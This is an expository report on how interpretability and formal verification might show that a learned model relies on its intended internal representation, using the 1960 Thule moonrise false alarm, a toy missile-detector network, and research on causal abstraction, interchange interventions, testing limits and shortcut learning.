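# Proving that a learned model relies on the intended internal representation

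## The 1960 moonrise alarm and three grades of assurance

A learned model is a computer program whose general form is chosen by engineers. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Such a model can give right answers for the wrong reason. A program meant to recognise incoming missiles may have learned to recognise strong radar echoes, and if every strong echo in the training data came from a missile, nobody who looks only at the program's answers could tell the difference. Two fields work on how to show, with evidence up to and including proof, that a model depends on what its designers intended. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained models, and formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement.

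A false alarm at an American radar station in 1960 is a simple example, although the computer followed rules written by people rather than rules it had learned.

### The alarm at Thule

In the late 1950s the United States Air Force began to build the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), three radar sites that watched the northern approaches from the Soviet Union. The first site was at Thule, Greenland. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history, describes four antennas there, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, that swept the sky in two flat "fans" at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A computer could use the position, course and speed of any object that crossed the fans to estimate its trajectory and landing area. The results went to NORAD, the North American air defence command in Colorado Springs.

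BMEWS was meant to give commanders time to respond to a missile attack, but it gave them only about fifteen minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records. Officials saw the danger in this before the radars were running. Analysts for the National Security Council doubted that such a system could give early warning with high confidence, and they judged it "essential" not to launch missiles, which cannot be recalled, on a false warning.

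On 5 October 1960, days after Thule began operating, radar echoes from the rising moon set off alarm level five at NORAD, then the highest level. Ray records that the radar reported something crossing its lower fan and, twenty minutes later, its upper one. No predictions of impact followed, and the NORAD staff treated the alarm as false. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the same account and adds that the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, also dismissed the alarm.

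Other accounts are more dramatic. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says that NORAD received signals of a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) says that an informal conference rejected the warning on common-sense grounds: international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. Smith took the story from a 1972 book that relied on newspaper reports from December 1960. The two official histories mention neither the percentage nor Khrushchev. Perhaps both accounts of the reasoning are true, since officers who saw no impact points on their displays may also have remembered where Khrushchev was. But the official version makes the episode look less like a close call than the popular one does. All the accounts agree that the equipment was working and that the system mistook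 the moon for missiles.

The planners had anticipated some causes of false alarms, but not the moon. The Air Force's formal requirement of November 1957, as Ray summarises it, asked for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. After the moonrise alarm, each repair dealt with a cause that the staff had already encountered. Engineers installed a filter that kept moon echoes out of the computer, then suppressed spurious reports caused by vehicles driving near the antennas and by signal generators used in maintenance. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms at Thule and at the second site, in Alaska, until another modification in July 1961.

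### Smith's question

Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, told the story in a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. By then the Defense Department had spent ten years and many millions of dollars on program verification, a branch of computer science in which researchers try to prove programs correct. Smith wrote that such a proof would not have prevented the alarm.

A proof of correctness shows only that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification, a formal statement of the behaviour the designers want. It does not show that the specification suits the world, and its writers are as likely to forget the moon as the programmers are. Smith built a general argument about computers and models on this point, and it has drawn replies. The 1957 requirement supports him as far as one document can. It was not a formal specification, but it had a clause about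 false alarms, and a program proven to reject every meteor and every atmospheric disturbance could still have mistaken the moon for a raid.

### Neural networks, and two ways to check them

Today, an engineer who wanted to train a warning system would probably use a neural network, which is a function made of many small arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each input number, such as a radar reading, by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The units in each later layer do the same with the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer gives the output. A unit's activation is the number it produces on a given input.

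A common choice for the nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so that ReLU(0.4) = 0.4 and ReLU(−0.3) = 0. A unit with two inputs x1 and x2 then computes

ReLU(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b),

where training fixes the weights w1 and w2 and the constant b. Large networks have billions of such numbers.

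Some of the intermediate quantities a network computes carry information about something in the world. Such a quantity is usually called a representation, or latent variable. It might be the activation of one unit, or a direction in a layer, meaning a particular weighted sum of the activations of many units. Nothing in the network is labelled. An engineer could at least have searched the 1960 program for a rule about the moon, but in a network the corresponding rule, if there is one, is spread over the weights.

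That leaves checking by other means, for which software engineering distinguishes testing from verification. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, a June 2017 post, Goodfellow and Papernot define testing as running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as giving a convincing argument that the system will behave properly across a very wide range of conditions. An engineer who tries a network on 10,000 recordings and sees three errors has learned that at least three inputs cause failure. A safety guarantee requires an upper limit on the number of failing inputs, which no number of further recordings can establish. Goodfellow and Papernot quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." In their own example, an image classifier might withstand one quick method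 of constructing misleading inputs and still fail against slower, more thorough methods.

Statistical learning theory offers a partial solution by providing bounds that a network's error rate is unlikely to exceed. But these bounds usually hold only for inputs drawn from the same source as the training data, and Goodfellow and Papernot add that they are often too conservative to be useful to engineers. The first limitation matters more in the moonrise case, because a bound on errors for inputs like last year's doesn't cover a new kind of input when it first appears.

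In 2017 they described the verification of neural networks as in its "infancy". The earliest system they discuss, from 2010, handled networks with one hidden layer of fewer than a dozen units. A later one handled image classifiers of realistic size, but only by assuming that some units did not matter for a given input, so an attacker who manipulated one of those units could escape detection. Reluplex, also from 2017, gained its speed by using the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear.

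These numbers are now out of date, but the form of the guarantee matters more than the size of the networks. All these programs tried to prove that the network's answer stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood of a chosen input. Without a recording of a moonrise, engineers have no input to build that neighbourhood around. They could instead use a region large enough to include echoes of every kind, but then they would have to specify the right answer for every part of it, and that specification might leave out the moon.

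### Wentworth's Moonrise Problem

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, turned Smith's example into a research question in *The Moonrise Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post most likely dates from after July 2025, because it is not among the dated posts under his user name, johnswentworth, from October 2024 to July 2025, and a reader's comment on it cites a November 2024 news report as recent.

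Wentworth accepts Smith's answer. He argues that if the engineers did not think of the moon when they wrote the program, they would not have thought of it when they wrote the specification. But he thinks it is possible in principle to build warning software that copes with moonrises and other complications without engineers foreseeing them, without exhaustive data about them, and without merely hoping that the model will generalise as intended. He claims it is also possible in principle to prove that the software will, with high probability, keep working in situations nobody planned for.

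To make this concrete, Wentworth imagines a future system that learns to model many kinds of raw data together, such as satellite pictures, radar readings, and newspaper text that would include Khrushchev's travels. The system would turn random noise into realistic data of all these kinds at once, as present-day image generators do for pictures. Because it embodies a probability distribution over the data, its operators could also use it to make predictions. Wentworth assumes that it predicts well even when conditions differ from those in training, but he does not specify how to train it.

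This is a large assumption, and he defends it partly by arguing that a system without such ability is probably not very dangerous yet. That defence suits a general worry about powerful AI better than his own example, because a warning system's bad predictions are dangerous if anyone acts on them. The assumption still helps isolate the question he cares about, which is what remains to be shown once the model's predictive skill is no longer in doubt.

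Wentworth rejects the obvious way to get an alarm out of such a system, which is supervised training on examples that engineers have labeled with the right answer. They could add a yes-or-no signal to the data, meaning "a nuclear exchange has begun", and have the system predict it along with everything else, but there are no real examples to learn from. (He mentions Hiroshima and Nagasaki and sets them aside as probably misleading about a present-day exchange.) Engineers would have to simulate attacks and quiet nights, and their simulations would omit whatever they had not thought of, for the same reason that specifications do. So he is willing to assume that a model trained on real data will cope with new real data, but not that a model trained on invented data will.

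A network trained on simulated raids might happen to handle the moon correctly, but the argument shows that the engineers would have no good reason to count on it. For a system that could help start a war, this is nearly as bad as training that is sure to fail.

Wentworth proposes looking inside the model instead. He supposes that a model that predicts news, radar and satellite pictures well enough should already contain some internal indicator of whether a nuclear exchange has begun, even if no one trained it to report one. He doubts that this latent variable is the activation of a single unit, finds a direction in one layer more plausible, and thinks it most likely takes a form that researchers have yet to work out. The Moonrise Problem is to find mathematical results about this variable that would together establish that a warning system built on it will work robustly.

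He separates three grades of success. A system works if it gives right answers on the cases people have tried. It works robustly if it also gives right answers on cases nobody foresaw. It provably works robustly if someone has proved the main assumptions its robustness depends on.

The radar at Thule shows how far apart the lower two grades can be. With the moon filter installed, the system worked again until vehicles near the antennas and signal generators produced the next false reports. Working robustly and provably doing so need not differ in behaviour. The same network could be at either grade, depending on whether its owners have grounds for trusting it before the next surprise. Even at the top grade, the assurance is conditional in Wentworth's version, because he assumes the model's predictive skill without asking for a proof of it.

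He also tentatively lists properties that might suffice. The central idea is that many capable systems, including human brains, would arrive at the same internal variable. He says he may have missed something important.

He writes that a proof of robust correctness would look nothing like today's program verification and would probably borrow neither its theory nor its tools. He gives the same reason as Smith, that verification stops at the specification. This is a strong argument about the step from specification to world, but it does not settle whether verifiers could do a narrower job. An engineer might use one to prove that an alarm depends on a certain internal variable and on nothing else. The specification for that task would need to mention only the network, not missiles or the moon.

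### Four claims inside one phrase

Whether that narrower job is worth doing depends on what "relies on the intended representation" means. The intended concept is the thing in the world that the designers want the model to track, such as approaching missiles. The statement that the model relies on a representation of this concept combines four claims: presence, use, meaning and continued fit. This division is this report's own, not Smith's or Wentworth's. Each claim can fail even when those before it hold, as the invented cases below show.

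Presence is the claim that the information can be read out of the model's activations. Suppose a network learns to predict each radar sweep from the previous few, but never learns to distinguish one kind of rising object from another because accurate prediction doesn't require it. Then no combination of its activations distinguishes a raid from a moonrise, and an alarm built on those activations can't distinguish them either, however accurate the predictions are.

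Even if researchers find a direction in some layer that is high for missiles and low for the moon, the alarm may not depend on it. Suppose the output unit takes its value from a different direction, one that tracks the total strength of the echoes. Both directions will be high on every recording of a missile test, but when the moon rises, only the second will be high, and the alarm will sound anyway. The missing claim is use, which means that the output depends causally on the representation, and on nothing else that matters, over a stated set of inputs. The "nothing else" condition is needed because an alarm that sounds when either direction is high would also sound at moonrise.

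Meaning is the claim that the representation corresponds to the intended concept rather than a stand-in for it. Engineers could prove, for every possible radar input, that the alarm depends only on one internal variable, even if that variable tracks large objects rising above the horizon. Every missile in the training data was such an object, and so is the moon. This case comes closest to what happened in 1960, when hand-written rules treated certain patterns of echoes as missiles. The proof of use would still be valid during the false alarm. To find the fault, the engineers would have to compare the variable with things outside the network, a comparison that, according to Smith, proofs of correctness leave out.

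The last claim, continued fit, is that the intended concept still applies in the situations the system will meet. In Wentworth's example, cars and trucks form two clear groups until manufacturers fill the space between them with intermediate designs. The question "car or truck?" then has no good answer for the new models, though it still has one for the old models. The concept of a nuclear exchange could break down in the same way. Suppose one state detonates a nuclear weapon in orbit to disable satellites and its rival does the same, with neither aiming a warhead at anyone's territory. People who agreed about every earlier case might disagree about this one, and a variable that matched their shared concept exactly would not settle the disagreement. Wentworth thinks such a breakdown is at least detectable in principle, so the system could report an error and call in a human. Ray puts the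 expected warning time from BMEWS at 15 to 37 minutes, so that person would have had little time to decide whether the event counted as an exchange.

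## What it means for a model to rely on a representation

Before engineers can prove that an alarm relies on a particular internal variable, they need a statement precise enough to be true or false. A very small missile detector is enough to work one out. It is an invented example, with numbers simple enough to check by hand. Its two inputs both lie between 0 and 1: x1 is the strength of a radar echo, and x2 is the speed at which the object is closing in on the radar. Two units and an output follow:

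h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − 0.9)

y = h1 + 5·h2

The alarm sounds when y exceeds 0.25.

The designers want the alarm to depend on h1. That unit is positive only when echo strength and closing speed add up to more than 1, so it stays at zero for an object that isn't approaching, however strong the echo. The unit h2 does not depend on speed and responds only to the strongest echoes. If every echo above 0.9 in the training data came from a missile, training would not have penalized reliance on h2.

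A missile with (x1, x2) = (0.8, 0.9) gives h1 = 0.7 and h2 = 0. The output y is 0.7 and the alarm sounds, as it should. The rising moon returns the strongest possible echo and does not approach, so its input is (1, 0). This gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.1, which makes y = 0.5, and the alarm sounds again.

We can add a third unit, h3 = x2, whose outgoing weight is zero. Anyone can read the closing speed from h3, but the model doesn't use h3, because changing it cannot alter y.

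### Swapping activations

To test whether a model uses an activation, researchers change it and observe the output, a technique known as patching. Setting h1 to 50, for example, would change y, but no radar reading produces that value, so the result would be weak evidence of how the detector behaves in service. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by taking the new value from another input. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and records the activation, then runs it on a base input, overwrites the same activation with the recorded value, and lets the rest of the computation proceed.

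Let the base input be the missile at (0.8, 0.9) and the source input be (0.8, 0.1), an equally strong echo from something that is hardly approaching. Replacing the missile's h1 value of 0.7 with the source's value of 0 lowers y to 0 and cancels the alarm. Replacing the missile's h3 value of 0.9 with the source's value of 0.1 leaves y at 0.7. So for this pair of inputs, the alarm depends on h1 and not on h3.

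With the moon as the base, swapping h1 has no effect on the alarm. The moon's h1 is already 0, and a source with a high h1 only raises an output that was already above the threshold. One successful swap is therefore evidence about one pair of inputs, while the claim that the network relies on h1 covers a whole set of inputs.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition that covers every swap. It treats both the network and the algorithm it supposedly carries out as causal models. A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that computes it from other variables. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values and leaves the rules to compute the rest.

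For the detector, the intended algorithm has a single intermediate variable, T, for "threat". T is 1 when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.25 and 0 otherwise, and the alarm A is simply equal to T. To compare this algorithm with the network, one needs what Geiger and colleagues call an alignment, which has two parts. The first sorts the network's units into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a remainder that matches nothing. The second is a map for each group from activations to values of the variable. Here the inputs match themselves, h1 is the group for T, y is the group for A, and h2 and h3 are the remainder. The maps are:

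T = 1 if h1 > 0.25, and 0 otherwise

A = 1 if y > 0.25, and 0 otherwise

Together these maps turn any complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. Call the combined map τ. The alignment also fixes a map ω that translates interventions, so that setting h1 to 0.7 in the network becomes setting T to 1 in the algorithm. If L is the network and H the algorithm, then H is an abstraction of L when

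τ(Solve(L under i)) = Solve(H under ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers, where "Solve" means working out the values of all the variables. In words, it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm.

The grouping is an additional requirement. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under all matching interventions even when no one can locate a given variable in the network. An engineer who wants to know whether the alarm relies on h1 specifically needs an abstraction with separate groups, which the literature calls constructive.

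For the detector, the equation reduces to a single comparison. With h1 fixed at some value c, the network sounds the alarm when c + 5·h2 > 0.25, and the algorithm sounds it when c > 0.25. For every input with x1 at most 0.9, h2 is 0, so the two conditions are the same for any c. This proves that the network relies on h1 alone on those inputs. For the moon, the conditions differ because the h2 term adds 0.5, so the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network over all inputs.

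The proof shows that the model uses T, but it doesn't establish what T means. T is 1 whenever x1 + x2 exceeds 1.25, so a meteor with a strong echo heading for the radar would also set it to 1.

Geiger and colleagues study a larger case, which they call hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. They built a network by hand to carry out this algorithm, with four units for each intermediate result. With three possible shapes in four positions, there are only 81 inputs. There are 6,561 combinations of base and source when one intermediate result changes, and 531,441 when both change, each from its own source. They supply code that checks every combination. Exhaustive checking is a proof too, but it works only because the set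 of inputs is finite and small. The detector accepts any pair of real numbers between 0 and 1, so a proof about it has to cover a continuous region.

### How good a match is good enough

Trained networks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly, so researchers measure how closely they match. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. This score depends heavily on which swaps are sampled.

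Suppose an engineer draws base and source inputs for the detector uniformly from all possible values and swaps h1 each time. The accuracy works out to about 96 percent, which would be considered a good result in a research paper. If the engineer's recordings contain no echo above 0.9, the accuracy is 100 percent. When the base is the moon, it is about 28 percent, because the network sounds the alarm whatever h1 is, while the algorithm sounds it only for the minority of sources with a high enough h1.

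Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave three parts of their general measure of approximate abstraction adjustable: a distance between states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the results. They also cite an earlier proposal by Beckers and colleagues that takes the largest disagreement over all interventions instead of averaging. The largest disagreement is more useful for a warning system, since a single false alarm, such as one triggered by a moonrise, can cause trouble. Geiger and colleagues allow for this, noting that safety may require perfect faithfulness on some inputs and less on others.

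### Sufficiency and necessity

"The alarm relies on h1" can mean that h1 is sufficient for the output or necessary for it. A representation is sufficient if it reproduces the output by itself, with the other units held at a neutral value such as zero. It is necessary if the output fails without it. Among four inputs that set off the detector's alarm, h1 is both sufficient and necessary for one, only sufficient for another, only necessary for a third, and neither for the fourth.

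| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | 5·h2 | y | Alarm with h1 alone | Alarm with h1 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.9) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | yes | no |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | yes | yes |
| (0.93, 0.2) | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.28 | no | no |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | yes |

At (0.8, 0.9), h1 is both sufficient and necessary. At (1, 0.9), a missile with a very strong echo, h1 is sufficient but not necessary, because h2 would trigger the alarm without it. An engineer who only deleted units one at a time would see no failure here and conclude that neither unit mattered. At (0.93, 0.2), h1 is necessary but not sufficient, because neither unit reaches the threshold alone. At moonrise, h1 is neither sufficient nor necessary.

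So a claim of sufficiency needs an input region. It also needs a tolerance, because the output is a number and an approximate match may do. Write R for the region, δ for the tolerance, and y′ for the output with every unit except h1 set to zero. Then h1 is sufficient over R within δ if

|y − y′| ≤ δ for every input in R.

The gap is exactly 5·h2. It is 0 for all inputs with x1 up to 0.9, at most 0.1 for x1 up to 0.92, and at most 0.5 over the whole range. The statement "h1 is sufficient within 0.5" is true for every possible input, including the moon, but it is useless because the alarm threshold is only 0.25. A claim of sufficiency can be proved or refuted only if it specifies both R and δ.

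A claim of necessity must also specify a region, as well as which outputs should fail. Setting h1 to zero changes nothing when h1 is already zero, so the claim shouldn't predict a change on every input. A reasonable version is that every alarm in R stops when h1 is set to zero. This is true for x1 up to 0.9, because y equals h1 there, but two rows of the table are counterexamples over the whole range.

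### Can any network match any algorithm?

A precise definition can still be too easy to meet. For example, every network is a perfect abstraction of itself, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes is true but not very useful. This trivial case is harmless, but a more serious problem arises when the representation is not a single unit.

Trained networks often spread information about one thing over many units, and a single unit often carries information about several things. Researchers therefore describe a layer in new coordinates before they form groups. A reversible function, the alignment map, turns the layer's activations into the same number of new quantities. The experimenter swaps one of these quantities, then applies the inverse map to recover ordinary activations. Distributed alignment search adjusts the alignment map until the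 swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. In the original version, the map is a rotation, so each new quantity corresponds to a direction in the layer.

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if any reversible function is allowed. They make five assumptions:

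- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as sentences can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network already solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network.

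In the proof, no layer has lost any information about the input, so any value the algorithm would have computed by that stage is a function of the layer's activations, though perhaps a very complicated one. The alignment map can apply that function and store the result in a single new quantity. When the experimenter swaps that quantity, the inverse map can convert the altered state into activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map therefore performs the computation that is attributed to the network.

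Sutter and colleagues summarize this as a proof that any network can be mapped to any algorithm, but the theorem is slightly narrower because it requires the fifth assumption. It also doesn't cover the toy detector, since the inputs (0.8, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.1) give identical activations, which the second assumption forbids. However, Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers, the networks behind today's language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption before training. Large models are probably closer to meeting the theorem's conditions than the detector is.

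Their experiments go beyond the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task. In one, a language model reads a sentence that names two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and must supply the recipient's name. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. The Pythia models tested had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. With a flexible alignment map, swaps matched the algorithm perfectly even in untrained models with random weights. In a smaller experiment on hierarchical equality, an untrained network reached more than 80 percent.

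A network with random weights does not track the order of names in any useful sense, so a test that it passes can't be evidence that a trained network does. This is a strong argument against treating high interchange accuracy as evidence when the map is unrestricted. However, when Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the accuracy was low. They describe the map in their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting and suggest that the test should include generalisation to new inputs. That helps to expose maps found from limited data, but it wouldn't exclude the map in the theorem, which is perfect on every input by construction. Requiring the match to hold over a whole region therefore doesn't remove the difficulty either.

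### Restricting the map

The natural response is to allow only simple alignment maps. A map that can only rotate the layer can do much less of the computation itself, so a good match becomes informative again. The same experiments offer some support for this. For the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, and even before training started. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

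Using only linear maps requires assuming that the network encodes the relevant information linearly, as directions. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps to researchers who have reason to believe this about the features they study, but admit that they can't formally justify their own inclination to believe it. They cite evidence that the assumption doesn't hold in general, including work in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Geiger and colleagues had already called the assumption too restrictive to build into the theory. A researcher who uses only linear maps may miss a representation that exists. For someone trying to certify a warning system, that mistake does less harm than issuing a false certificate.

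Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. Suppose one direction in a layer distinguishes inputs by some feature, and an unrelated direction steers the output. A map that mixes the two can make the feature appear to control the output, although it does not in normal operation.

The idle unit h3 shows how this can happen in the toy detector. With (0.8, 0.1) as the base and (0.1, 0.9) as the source, neither input sets off the alarm. Both h1 and h2 are zero for both inputs, and only h3 differs, at 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose we then change the base's position along the direction halfway between h2 and h3 to match the source's, without moving perpendicular to that direction. Both units must rise by 0.4. With h2 at 0.4, y is 2 and the alarm sounds. Closing speed seems to drive the alarm through this direction, yet h3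 has no influence on the output and h2 does not depend on closing speed.

A careful engineer could catch this example, because no radar reading takes h2 above 0.1. Real cases can be harder. In the language models that Sutter and colleagues studied, the model may use the steering direction for other inputs, so the state after the swap may not look strange. Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer has both kinds of direction and the inputs are well enough separated along them. The same holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

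They then found such maps in practice. In a model with about a billion parameters, they made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to decide whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English does not have. Their second case is more worrying because the feature was plausible. Other researchers had proposed that a model adding two-digit numbers might keep an internal "carry the one" variable. Rotations had not revealed it in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but a slightly more flexible linear map revealed a pair of directions in which swaps changed the tens digit as predicted. Deleting those directions lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent.

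The deletion tests necessity, and its result conflicts with that of the swaps, but it is not quite conclusive. Deleting random pairs of directions left accuracy at 99.12 ± 0.13 percent, so the chosen pair may have contributed slightly, and models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Still, the result is a good reason to require evidence of necessity, as well as successful swaps, before concluding that a model uses a representation.

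These results most weaken claims about representations found by computer search. The claim about h1 required no search, since it concerns a unit chosen in advance, uses the simplest possible map, and follows from the formula for y. An engineer who specifies a direction beforehand and then proves that the output depends on it is in a similar position. If the engineer found the direction by optimising a match, the match is weak evidence, and the proof must rest on other evidence.

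### When several explanations fit

A simple map does not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria pick out one explanation of a network's behaviour, using networks small enough that they could list the candidates. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

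They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network's units and connections that still gave the right answers with everything else removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they counted the ways to label its units as logic gates (AND, OR and so on) consistently with the activations, and the average was about 536. Then they worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for exclusive-or and searching the network for places where the effects of swaps matched each one. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

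As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, but did not bring it down to one explanation.

Some of this abundance comes from the criteria. Running a circuit by itself tests only whether it is sufficient, and a network with spare capacity can easily contain several sufficient circuits, just as either unit of the detector is enough to sound the alarm at (1, 0.9). The inputs were also noisy copies of four points, so many explanations could fit them and still differ elsewhere. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that would require an explanation to account for everything it leaves out. But redundancy can't explain all of the abundance, because the 159 matches passed a test based on swaps.

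It is less clear whether the problem carries over to large models, where nobody can list all the candidates. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that such networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why.

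They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but give identical predictions, and they don't treat this as a problem. An explanation of a network may likewise be sufficient if it lets people predict and control the network.

This relaxed view seems right for a guarantee over a stated region. If engineers have proved that h1 determines the output for every input in R, another correct description does not weaken the proof. But the choice of description matters when they use it to predict what the network will do outside R. For echoes no stronger than 0.9, "the output is h1" and "the output is h1 + 5·h2" are both exactly right, and no swap between two such inputs can distinguish them. At moonrise, the first description gives an output of 0, which raises no alarm, and the second gives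 0.5, which raises one.

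## What tests and interventions can establish

Suppose an engineer runs the missile detector on n inputs and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p per input, and the inputs are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, very nearly,

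p = 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Ten thousand clean tests therefore give a bound of 0.03 percent, and a bound of one in a billion takes three billion clean tests.

Like the bounds from statistical learning theory, this one covers only inputs from the same source as the tests. Even for those inputs, a small failure rate can mean frequent failures. Suppose the detector takes one reading a second and raises one false alarm a day, at moonrise. A day has 86,400 readings, so 10,000 readings picked at random would include no false alarms about 89 percent of the time. The bound of 0.03 percent would be correct, but the detector would still raise a false alarm every day.

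### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli did this kind of calculation for software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Such software is usually required to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. A program that just meets the stricter figure for a ten-hour mission fails about once in 10 billion hours. Someone testing a single copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate.

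They also considered ways around the problem, such as fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to below 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

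Another was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. Such experiments can show that failures aren't independent, but they can't show that failures are independent at the reliability these systems need, because the joint failures would take too long to observe. Learned models probably make this worse, because three detectors trained on the same recordings could easily all be misled by strong echoes.

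One exception is a system that handles one input a month, which could be tested to this standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second and somebody knew the right answers. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, and a warning radar's rate is closer to that than to one a month.

Engineers have largely accepted that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of the international safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges this limit, though it highly recommends such testing at its strictest level. The limit doesn't show that proofs do better. Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment could settle whether formal verification produces more reliable software than voting does, at least in the ultra-high range, so the case for proof has to rest on what the proof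 covers.

### Right answers from the wrong part of an X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays, often with high reported accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) investigated what these networks had learned. The researchers designed a model representative of dozens of published studies, made hundreds of slight variants of it, and classified thousands of X-rays, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*. The models performed worse on images from new datasets.

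The models trained to detect COVID-19 from lung images relied on differences in how the images were made. In many of the training sets, the COVID-19 images came from one collection and the other images from somewhere else, so any feature that identified the collection also identified the disease. A model that uses this shortcut will also do well on a test set drawn from the same mixture, so a high score on that test set is no evidence that a model recognises diseased lungs.

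New data exposed the problem here, but it won't always. In the 2020 preprint of the study, DeGrave and colleagues warned that testing on outside data isn't enough, because a shortcut may keep working in new hospitals. For instance, if most hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a model that recognises bedside X-rays could do well in most hospitals. The researchers wanted hospitals to require some explanation of a model's decisions before using it. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts* reported that at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though perhaps only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent.

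These models date from the first year of the pandemic, so their flaws are weak evidence about medical AI today. But the limit on what a test score can show has not changed. Researchers have since developed stricter experiments on the inside of a network, mostly using small networks trained for tasks where people already know a correct method.

### Four axioms and a logic puzzle

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out what such an experiment ought to check. They treat an explanation of a network as a short program that people can read, with one step for each stage of the network. At each stage the researcher also supplies two translations. One reads the network's activations as symbols, and the other writes symbols back as activations. The explanation is acceptable if four axioms hold at every stage, each for all but a small fraction ε of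 the inputs:

- Prefix equivalence: run the network and the program from the start to the same stage. The network's activations, read as symbols, match the program's symbols.
- Component equivalence: read the activations just before a stage and run only that step of the program on them. The result matches what the network produces at that stage.
- Prefix replaceability: run the program up to a stage, write its symbols back as activations, and let the network finish. The final output is the one the network would have given anyway.
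- Component replaceability: let the program replace a single stage, while the network computes everything before and after it. Again the final output stays the same.

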